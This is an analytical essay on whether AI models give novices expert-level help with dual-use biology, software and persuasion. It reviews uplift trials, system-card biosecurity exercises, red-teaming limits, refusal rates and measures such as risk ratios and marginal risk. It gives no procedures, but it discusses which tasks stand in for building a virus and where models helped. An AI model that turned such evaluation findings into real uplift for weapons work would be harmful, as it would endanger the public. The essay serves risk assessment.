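# Whether current AI models already compress expertise, automate software work and cheapen persuasion, and what this implies for misuse

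## What is the argument, and what would count as evidence for it?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into computers, defrauding strangers, spreading propaganda under false names or planning an attack with a biological weapon. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time. These are mainly large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and other data and then write text or computer code on request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build some of the best known. Nobody can study the misuse of models that do not exist yet, so people who warn about misuse usually start from what current models can do.

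Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Current models narrow the gap between what untrained and trained people can do (expertise compression).
2. Current models carry out software work with little or no human help.
3. Current models make it cheaper to persuade people.
4. Current models increase the effect that one person or a small group can have, through a computer, on distant systems, people or money (remote leverage).
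5. Expertise, software, persuasion and reach are inputs to serious harm, and a shortage of them is part of what holds attackers back.
6. Models are getting better at all four.
7. So serious misuse of coming frontier models is plausible, and soon.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is a representative example of the worried view. The institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reports that they are overtaking human experts in a growing number of fields and concludes that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, add that criminals and state-linked hackers already use these systems, and that several companies put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because they could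 not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Neither document reaches step 7. The institute says its report is not a forecast, and Bengio and colleagues call the evidence uneven because it is solid for some harms but depends on laboratory studies and theory for others. Both documents cover models only up to late 2025, and those models are no longer the frontier.

### Which steps can anyone measure?

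Steps 1 to 4 can be measured, at least in principle, once someone specifies the task, the people and the comparison. For example, researchers could compare how many beginners finish a laboratory procedure with a model's help and how many finish it with a search engine. Step 6 is only partly measurable. Researchers can plot the scores of successive models on the same test, but whether the trend will continue and whether better scores mean more useful help are both matters of judgement.

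Step 5 is mostly judgement. A would-be poisoner may lack knowledge, but may also lack materials, money, somewhere to work, patience or the will to go through with it. If what they lack is something no model supplies, a better model changes little. Past attacks offer some guidance, but there have been few of the worst kinds.

Step 7 depends on all of this and adds guesses about motives, safeguards and defenders. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) illustrates what it takes to quantify this step. It builds nine models of cyberattack scenarios and, for each one, estimates how much AI help would change each factor in the total risk. The estimates came from human experts and from language models set to imitate experts. The paper presents the totals as a starting point for further work and warns against reading them as predictions. That seems right, because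 the totals are calculated from opinions, even if the arithmetic is exact.

"Plausible" is also vague. One reader will take it to mean a one-in-three chance and another a one-in-a-hundred chance, and both may want to act if the harm is large enough. Sceptics often accept much of steps 1 to 4 but object to the jump to step 7.

### Models, agents and who controls them

How people access a model affects the whole argument. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can therefore train it to refuse some requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts and shut them down. These measures are called safeguards.

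An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and alter. (An open-source model, strictly speaking, also comes with its code and training data.) *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the effects of releasing the parameters. More people get access to the model, and they can run it on their own machines and customise it, including by training away its refusals. The developer cannot see what they do with it or take the copies back, and so loses the control over its use that the developer of a closed model keeps.

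An agent is a model set up to take many steps towards a goal using tools, such as a browser or a terminal. Engineers write software around the model, called a scaffold, that gives it access to the tools and returns the results to it. The same model does better with a better scaffold, so what it can do depends partly on the scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its tests may underestimate the most a model can do, partly because it does not always build a scaffold for the specific task.

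### Uplift, as a ratio and as a difference

Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with the best tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions of the term. Researchers at the think tank RAND count any gain in human performance, the UK institute refers to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model over another, with no people involved. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, object to the word because access to AI sometimes makes no difference to people's work or makes it worse.

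When the outcome is success or failure, uplift has two common measures. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. The risk difference is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, in percentage points. "Risk" here means the chance of succeeding; the term comes from medicine, where it usually means the chance of falling ill.

The two can give opposite impressions. Consider a hypothetical experiment with one hard task and one easy task. For each task, 100 people have only the internet and another 100 also have a model.

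| Task | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 in 100 | 4 in 100 | 4.0 | 3 points |
| Easy | 50 in 100 | 75 in 100 | 1.5 | 25 points |

Whether the model helps more with the hard task or the easy one depends on whether we compare success rates by ratio or by difference. The model quadruples the success rate on the hard task and raises it by only half on the easy one. But it helps 25 more people in every hundred succeed at the easy task, compared with three more at the hard one.

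To estimate the extra harm, we need the difference between the success rates with and without AI, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of additional successes. With 1,000 attempts at each task, AI adds 30 successes at the hard task and 250 at the easy one. But the 30 would do far more harm if each killed thousands of people and each success at the easy task cost a bank a few hundred pounds. Neither figure measures risk without an estimate of how many people would try and what each success would do.

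Ratios are also unstable when the baseline is low. If two people in the internet-only group had managed the hard task instead of one, the ratio would have fallen from 4 to 2, but the difference only from 3 points to 2. When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio has no finite value. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which recommends the ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift, treats it as infinite in that case and calls for the closest scrutiny, on the grounds that the model has made an incapable person capable. That inference requires a large comparison group, because a group of 20 people with a true success rate of 10% would still produce no successes about one time in eight.

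Vaccaro and colleagues also like the ratio because it has no units, so gains in accuracy, speed and experts' marks can be compared. Such comparisons can mislead, because a plan whose mark rises from two out of ten to four has doubled its score but may be just as certain to fail. Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which divides the odds of success (successes per failure) in one group by the odds in the other. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but higher when success is common. The easy task above, for example, has an odds ratio of 3 and a risk ratio of 1.5.

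### Marginal risk

Uplift concerns how well people perform a task. Marginal risk is the risk, large or small, that a model adds to society beyond what existing tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues worked out the idea for open-weight models in a procedure with six steps: name the threat and who would carry it out, establish how much of that risk already exists, identify existing defences, look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, ask how easily new defences could meet the added risk, and state the assumptions. They applied this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged that six had left out steps.

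A large uplift doesn't always mean a large marginal risk. A model might make a beginner much better at writing fraudulent emails and yet add little risk, if spam filters catch well-written emails as readily as clumsy ones. A small uplift per person can also add a lot of risk if millions of people get it.

A claim that a model's marginal risk is low means little unless it states what the model is being compared with. If last year's open-weight model already gives a certain kind of help, a new model that gives the same help has no marginal risk relative to it. But over a long run of releases, each model could be only slightly more useful to an attacker than the one before, while together they add a great deal of risk relative to a world with only the internet.

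### From test scores to crimes

The evidence on steps 1 to 4 is of four kinds. In order of closeness to real harm, beginning with the most remote, they are:

1. tests of a model alone;
2. tests of people working with a model;
3. effects in the field, where people use AI for their own purposes;
4. recorded misuse.

A police file is closer to real misuse than an experiment with volunteers, and researchers can learn more about criminals from it. But a good experiment provides more rigorous evidence of cause and effect.

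The most common test of a model on its own is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers can rerun benchmarks cheaply on every new model, but the questions sometimes leak into the training data, and well-defined questions leave out much of what makes real work hard. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the poor match between a model's test results before release and its usefulness or risk afterwards. In red-teaming, specialists try to draw harmful output from a model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists but cannot establish that a whole population of non-experts would gain from it. Red-teamers typically stop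 when the model produces harmful text, without checking whether a user could act on it or could have found it on the web.

A benchmark score is not enough to show what people can do with a model, because the user still has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and do the work. Tests of models alone and trials with people have already given different results. This gap matters less for agents, because if a model can carry out an intrusion from start to finish, the person who starts it needs little expertise.

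Researchers measure AI's effect on people with a randomised controlled trial, which assigns participants by chance to a group with AI or one without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in talent, training and effort, so a large enough gap in results can be attributed to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues want a third condition in which the model does the task alone, to find out whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on its answers.

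Such trials have become harder to run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that search engines now have AI built in, so an "internet only" group may get some AI help anyway, and that participants can consult a chatbot at home. Both problems lower the measured uplift without changing how much AI actually helps people. "Novice" also covers a range of expertise. Gupta and colleagues required their chemistry participants to have passed at least one college-level course but not to have finished a degree in the subject, so they were not typical of the general public.

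Researchers disagree about the burden of proof. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold than usual for announcing a new effect of AI: a result that chance alone would produce less than once in 200 trials, rather than the conventional once in 20. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the convention because they consider a false alarm less serious than missing a model that gives an attacker enough help to succeed. They therefore want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also want positive evidence that an effect is small before anyone calls a model safe. For misuse, this requirement for positive evidence seems more important than the one for larger trials, because a small trial that finds "no significant difference" may have had too few people to detect one.

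Even a large and careful trial leaves open how much AI helps real attackers. Volunteers work for hours or weeks on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and they face no police and no suppliers who refuse suspicious orders. A real attacker faces both, but may also have years to spend and a stronger motive. Field evidence, such as how fast companies produce software or how much money banks lose to fraud, reflects real conditions but lacks the controls of a trial. Access to AI is not randomly assigned among criminals, so a rise in fraud after a model's release could have several causes. Criminals may also gain less from a model than honest office workers do, because they have to avoid detection and their targets can use AI too.

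Recorded misuse is the closest thing to direct evidence for the conclusion. A single well-documented case proves that a kind of misuse can happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens, and it seldom shows whether the same person would have managed with older tools. The record is also incomplete, because companies can report only the misuse they notice on their own systems, and developers can't see what people do with open-weight models on private computers. Cases also take time to come to light, and by then the model involved may be a generation or two old. A short list of known cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

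## Do models give novices the knowledge of experts?

In the most direct test so far, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave hard biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex experiments and let some of them use AI. The problems were "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons, and "in silico", meaning that all the work happens on a computer.

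Fifty-seven people took part in two groups. Ten had backgrounds mostly outside science, such as degrees in English, film and psychology. Over two months they worked through written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Most of them did a single long coding task and were randomly assigned to do it with or without AI. Participants with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When working without AI, participants had ordinary web search with the AI summaries switched off. Time limits ran from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

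Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks, which covered topics such as faults in virology experiments, the handling of human pathogens and the control of simulated laboratory robots. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as likely to get a question right, but still got more than four in five wrong. The headline figure, that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio and overstates the change in accuracy.

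The scoring helps explain why both numbers are so low. On three of the sets, participants had to pick every correct statement from a list, usually without knowing how many there were, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Someone guessing at a list of four statements would succeed one time in sixteen. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, so a search engine seems to have barely helped them. Novices with AI scored 27.7%. On a similar test about human pathogens, AI raised the score from 10.4% to 41.3%. Novices with AI also scored higher than those with only the internet when Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, so the result doesn't depend on the strict scoring.

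### Did the novices really beat the experts?

Experts had answered four of the question sets using the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The novices scored 27.7% on the virology test, against 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, against 31.0%. The experts did better on a test of basic molecular biology methods, scoring 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

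The comparison favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30. Some experts would surely have scored higher with another hour. On these questions, AI brought novices up to roughly the level of experts without it. But the trial had no group of experts with AI, so we can't tell from it whether the gap closes when both have it. The missing group matters less for misuse than it would for, say, wages, because a would-be attacker only has to know enough to succeed, not keep up with experts.

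Other weaknesses could push the result either way. The same ten people were given all of the written questions, more than 200, and several of them may have been unusually good or bad at working with a chatbot. Some participants had experience in testing language models, which most novices lack. Everyone knew whether they had AI, and participants on hourly pay without it may have given up sooner. But some of the internet-only group may have secretly used a chatbot, which would hide part of the benefit. I would not put much weight on the second decimal place of 4.16, but a gap as wide as 5.1% against 27.7% is hard to explain by differences in motivation.

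The only set on which AI made no difference was a long virology design task, where novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the published paper that the task was based on. They suspect that this left models less to add, because novices only had to read the relevant literature, not find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

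Refusals seem to have been rare overall. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That figure includes anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it, because the researchers used language models and text searches to look for signs of trouble in mostly free-text responses. Participants could also take a refused question to another model. SecureBio, a biosecurity group whose staff worked on the trial, found in separate tests that Claude Opus 4 and the later GPT-5.4 refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of the same sets, but only 11% of the participants used Opus 4.

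### Why models alone often beat the people using them

On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices who could consult models. On the molecular biology test, the model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

Part of this gap arises because Zhang and colleagues compared the novices with the best model, which they identified after marking the answers. The novices had to choose a model without knowing which was best. On the pathogen test, they scored about the same as the average model.

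The rest probably comes from what novices do with correct answers. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Although checking is normally a good habit, it can lead novices to reject correct answers, because they have little basis for choosing between two confidently worded answers about a subject like cell culture. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which fits this explanation but is only a correlation.

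On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI by contrast outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended problems. But the trial used only 18 of these questions, and a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online.

A medical trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger gap between how well models did alone and how well people did with them. The trial gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than a control group who could use any source they liked. Users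 often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial could paste in the biology questions as written, whereas someone with a real problem has to describe it first, which takes some knowledge.

Novices also have trouble telling when they are right. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for participants without it. If a procedure had five steps, each depending on an answer with a 45% chance of being right, the whole procedure would succeed about one time in fifty, assuming the errors were independent and nobody corrected them. This exaggerates the difficulty, because many real steps are easier than these questions and people can notice a failure and try again. Still, someone with a respectable exam score can have a very poor chance of finishing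 a long task, even without counting the difficulty of doing the work by hand.

### Trained biologists with newer models

The models in that trial are well over a year old. Novices with AI scored 27.7% on the virology test, while Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on its own in September 2026. Nobody has published a repeat of the novice trial with models this strong. But Anthropic has run trials with more highly trained people, which it describes in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. These trials mostly used models without the usual safeguards, so they measure what a model can do rather than what the public can get from it.

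Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, released earlier in 2026, by asking biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. They had 16 hours of working time. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. (The sometimes quoted total of 33 participants includes five runs by the model alone.) Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

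The biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than those who had only the internet. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the biologists who used Opus 4.6. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures. Since one critical failure is enough to make a protocol fail, the improvement matters mainly as a sign that models are getting better, or if the user has someone who can find and fix the remaining mistakes.

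The five runs without a person averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists using the same model. The groups are too small to distinguish the two results, but having a PhD biologist involved made no visible difference to the average.

In a separate trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario on paper. Expert graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model repeatedly elaborated users' unworkable ideas without questioning them. Biodefence specialists, by contrast, could generally work with the model towards a plan they judged largely feasible. They also said the model seemed most helpful in the fields they knew least about. One of them said this might be because people don't notice errors outside their own field. The same caution applies to every study in which users rate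 the help they got.

Later exercises compared specialists with other biologists. In one for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic paired six PhD-level biologists with people skilled in using language models and asked the teams to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and two of those were among the world's leading experts on the disease in question. The other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

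Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell who had written which report. The specialists' remaining advantage was in spotting small technical problems, such as a conflict between several resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

With five or six teams, one strong or weak biologist can reverse the order, so the change between June and September probably means nothing. Neither exercise included teams without AI. The graders' expert guess was that the June reports would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, instead of 16 hours. The two exercises suggest that a general biologist with a good model, and someone who knows how to use it, can do a specialist's planning work at close to a specialist's standard. All of the "generalists" had doctorates in biology,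 so the results are weak evidence about what people without training in biology could do.

The newest results look similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 in biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November card for Mythos 5.2 on another exercise. A team of specialists in viruses that infect bacteria wrote the top-rated report, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's higher danger threshold, but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

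That higher threshold concerns models that can substitute for world-leading specialists in developing new weapons. A lower threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make known weapons. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached the lower threshold, though it admits that it is hard to be sure. This is a precaution, not a finding that a science graduate with Claude can build a weapon.

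### What happened in ordinary work

Before these trials, early studies by economists had found that AI helped less skilled workers most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed about 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company as it introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Workers solved 14% more problems per hour on average. New and low-skilled workers solved 34% more, while the most experienced gained little. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best workers, so it could pass on some of what they did.

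Two experiments from 2023 found that AI can help weaker workers more than stronger ones. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave writing tasks to 453 professionals. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and wrote better, and the gap between strong and weak writers shrank. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who started below average improved by 43% and those above average by 17%. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

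These workers were novices only in a loose sense. A new support worker has had some training and works on familiar problems, and a below-average consultant at a leading firm is still a professional.

Later trials have had more mixed results. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) studied 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble and found that individuals with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. Technical and commercial staff also became harder to tell apart by their proposals, much like the microbiologists and plant specialists. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) found that an AI adviser widened the gap between stronger and weaker small-business owners in Kenya. Those who had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly got about 8% worse. The weaker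 owners had tended to ask for help with harder problems. Nobody had set the owners a task, so they had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow.

Producing an expert's answer is also different from having an expert's knowledge. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Learning less may not matter for a single task, because the model will still be available afterwards. It matters more when something goes wrong and the user has to recognise it.

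### Does AI multiply expertise instead of replacing it?

David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that tools generally make existing expertise more valuable and do little for people who have none. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he expects AI to let people with foundational training do work now reserved for elite professionals, as nurse practitioners took on some of the work of doctors. He does not expect AI to make that training unnecessary. He illustrates the danger with a nail gun, which saves a roofer time but may injure an amateur.

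Much of the biology evidence fits Autor's view. General biologists extended their work into a neighbouring speciality, almost exactly as he predicts. In chemistry, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more useful help to users with more expertise, and its testers of Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. The results for the Kenyan business owners also fit, including for those who did worse.

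Zhang and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Autor's view. People with no foundation in biology used models much weaker than today's and outscored virologists. Non-experts in Anthropic's chemistry tests also did significantly better with Mythos 5 than a group with only the internet. A defender of Autor could reply that whoever writes an exam question has already done much of the expert's work by identifying the problem, stating it properly and listing the possible answers. That seems a fair explanation of why novices do so well on set questions and so much worse when they have to describe a problem themselves. It implies that models give novices an expert's answers more readily than an expert's judgement.

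The reply gets weaker as models need less from their users. Mythos Preview, working alone, wrote a protocol about as good as those the biologists wrote with it, whereas a nail gun cannot roof a house on its own. If models also learn to choose the problem, question bad ideas and notice their own mistakes, the user's expertise will stop mattering for planning, and Autor's comparison with tools will no longer hold there. They don't yet do this reliably. Testers of Mythos 5.1 still found guessed quantities, errors of scale and optimistic plans that the model revised only when someone objected.

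## Does that help carry over to work done by hand?

The largest experiment on whether AI helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work found no clear benefit. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The experiment used much the same models that helped novices outscore experts on written questions in the trial by Zhang and colleagues.

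*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The AI group could then choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the automatic safety filters that companies put on their public versions. Firewalls blocked the other group's access to AI, including the AI summaries in search engines.

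Participants attempted five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid (a warm-up), growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring the amount of a genetic molecule in a sample. Together the tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the middle three form the core of that work. Participants had a goal and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, learn to use the equipment and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

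Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), and so did five people without it (6.6%). Active Site gives these success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

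### How much nine successes can tell us

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Biologists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. A trial of about 150 people can detect gaps that large, but with only nine successes in total, luck strongly affects the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have done better than the other.

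If AI had doubled the odds of success, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, which means nine or ten people finishing instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If AI had tripled the odds, the trial would still have missed the effect about one time in four. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

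The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. The same counts give a 95% interval from about ten points worse with AI to about seven points better. The forecasters had expected a gain of 15 points, well outside that range, although the ratio they expected, 27 to 12, is inside the interval for the ratio. So we can be fairly confident that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of beginners to do the core tasks within eight weeks, but they may have turned a small chance of success into a somewhat larger one.

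### Smaller signs of help

The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The P value was 0.059, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. Counting equally large gaps in either direction would roughly double the P value. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts.

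Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. This comparison is less reliable than the full one because it excludes people who dropped out, and the two groups may have lost different kinds of people. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks separately, which made it more likely that one would look promising by chance.

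After seeing how few people finished, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. The model's best estimate is that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability of any benefit. For the core sequence the estimate is 1.32, even though fewer people completed it with AI than without, because the model also uses results from the other tasks. The best guess is therefore that AI gave a modest benefit, though it may have given none.

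AI users also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and at every step except the last one in assembling DNA, a larger share of the AI group succeeded in completing it. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task depend on one another. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so a group that starts better will tend to stay ahead. For each task separately, the estimated probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%.

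Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both they and the internet group named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Heavier AI users were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

### Clumsy hands or bad instructions?

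Many people attributed these results to novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. A model can describe how to handle living cells, but a novice still has to practise. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that much of the trouble had started earlier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA task.

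Before doing anything by hand, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and choose a way to join them, which can be done entirely on a computer. In the original data, 60 people in the AI group asked for materials and 56 of them asked for the right pieces, but only 12 completed the task. It looked as if nearly everyone had a sound plan and most then failed at the lab work.

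But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out which pieces people had combined in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used a wrong combination and another four had used an unsuitable joining method, which leaves 29 with an approach that could have worked.

| AI users who asked for materials (60 people) | First reading | Recount |
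|---|---|---|
| Had a workable approach | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable approach | 12 ÷ 56 = 21% | 12 ÷ 29 = 41% |
| Failed despite a workable approach | 44 | 17 |
| Failed with an unworkable approach | 4 | 31 |

On the first reading, 44 of the 48 failures happened after planning, but on the recount only 17 did. If all 60 people had had a workable approach and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

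That is probably too optimistic. People who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might have done worse than 41% even with the right plan. Counting only the last attempt could also mislead, because someone who began with the right pieces, made a mistake by hand and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as a planning failure. And 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed, so a lack of practical skill could still explain many of the failures.

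Wrong advice from models also can't explain why the internet group did about as badly, because that group had no models. 18% of its members completed the DNA task, against 16% of the AI group. On a puzzle the models should have been good at, they seem to have given people no advantage over a search engine, but not to have left them much worse off either.

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the models of mid-2025 with those of 2026. The newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most. They also handled poorly written prompts much better, which matters for novices. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find a larger benefit. This seems likely for the DNA task, where so many people had the wrong plan. It is less clear for growing cells, where the instructions were already fairly good and the remaining failures may be due more to a lack of practice.

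### What kind of tacit knowledge is hard to get?

People disagree about tacit knowledge partly because they use the term for very different skills. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, physical skill such as muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a team. They think the time each skill takes to learn matters more than which kind it is. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure correctly or recognise common failures takes weeks or months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months or years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

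Jia and colleagues, who also work at SecureBio, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience offers little protection. They point out that American institutions award about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences a year, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a biological engineering competition. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. But most of these students have teachers who notice their mistakes, and someone working alone in secret would not have that help.

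Participants in the Active Site trial had no teachers. With only the internet, 78% learned to measure small volumes accurately and 55% grew cells, a task that people traditionally learn from a mentor. These results support Jia and colleagues on basic skills. The much lower success rates on the other tasks are harder to interpret, because a beginner can fail at those through bad planning, bad technique or lack of time.

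Another explanation, from Hong and colleagues, is that novices cannot tell good advice from bad, which also seemed to happen with written questions. In the lab, a novice may order the wrong materials and lose days before discovering the mistake. AI users in the trial first requested DNA materials sooner than the internet group did, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

This explanation overlaps with the one about wrong advice, because a wrong answer does the most damage when nobody catches it. Either the user can learn enough to catch the errors, or the model can stop making them. A more accurate model would help even a user who learned nothing, and Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison suggests that models are making fewer errors in planning. Better advice would do less for someone whose hands are unsteady, or who can't see that a dish of cells looks unhealthy and so never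 asks about it.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1, which is older than most of the models in the Active Site trial. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 got through all three days, compared with one of the five without it.

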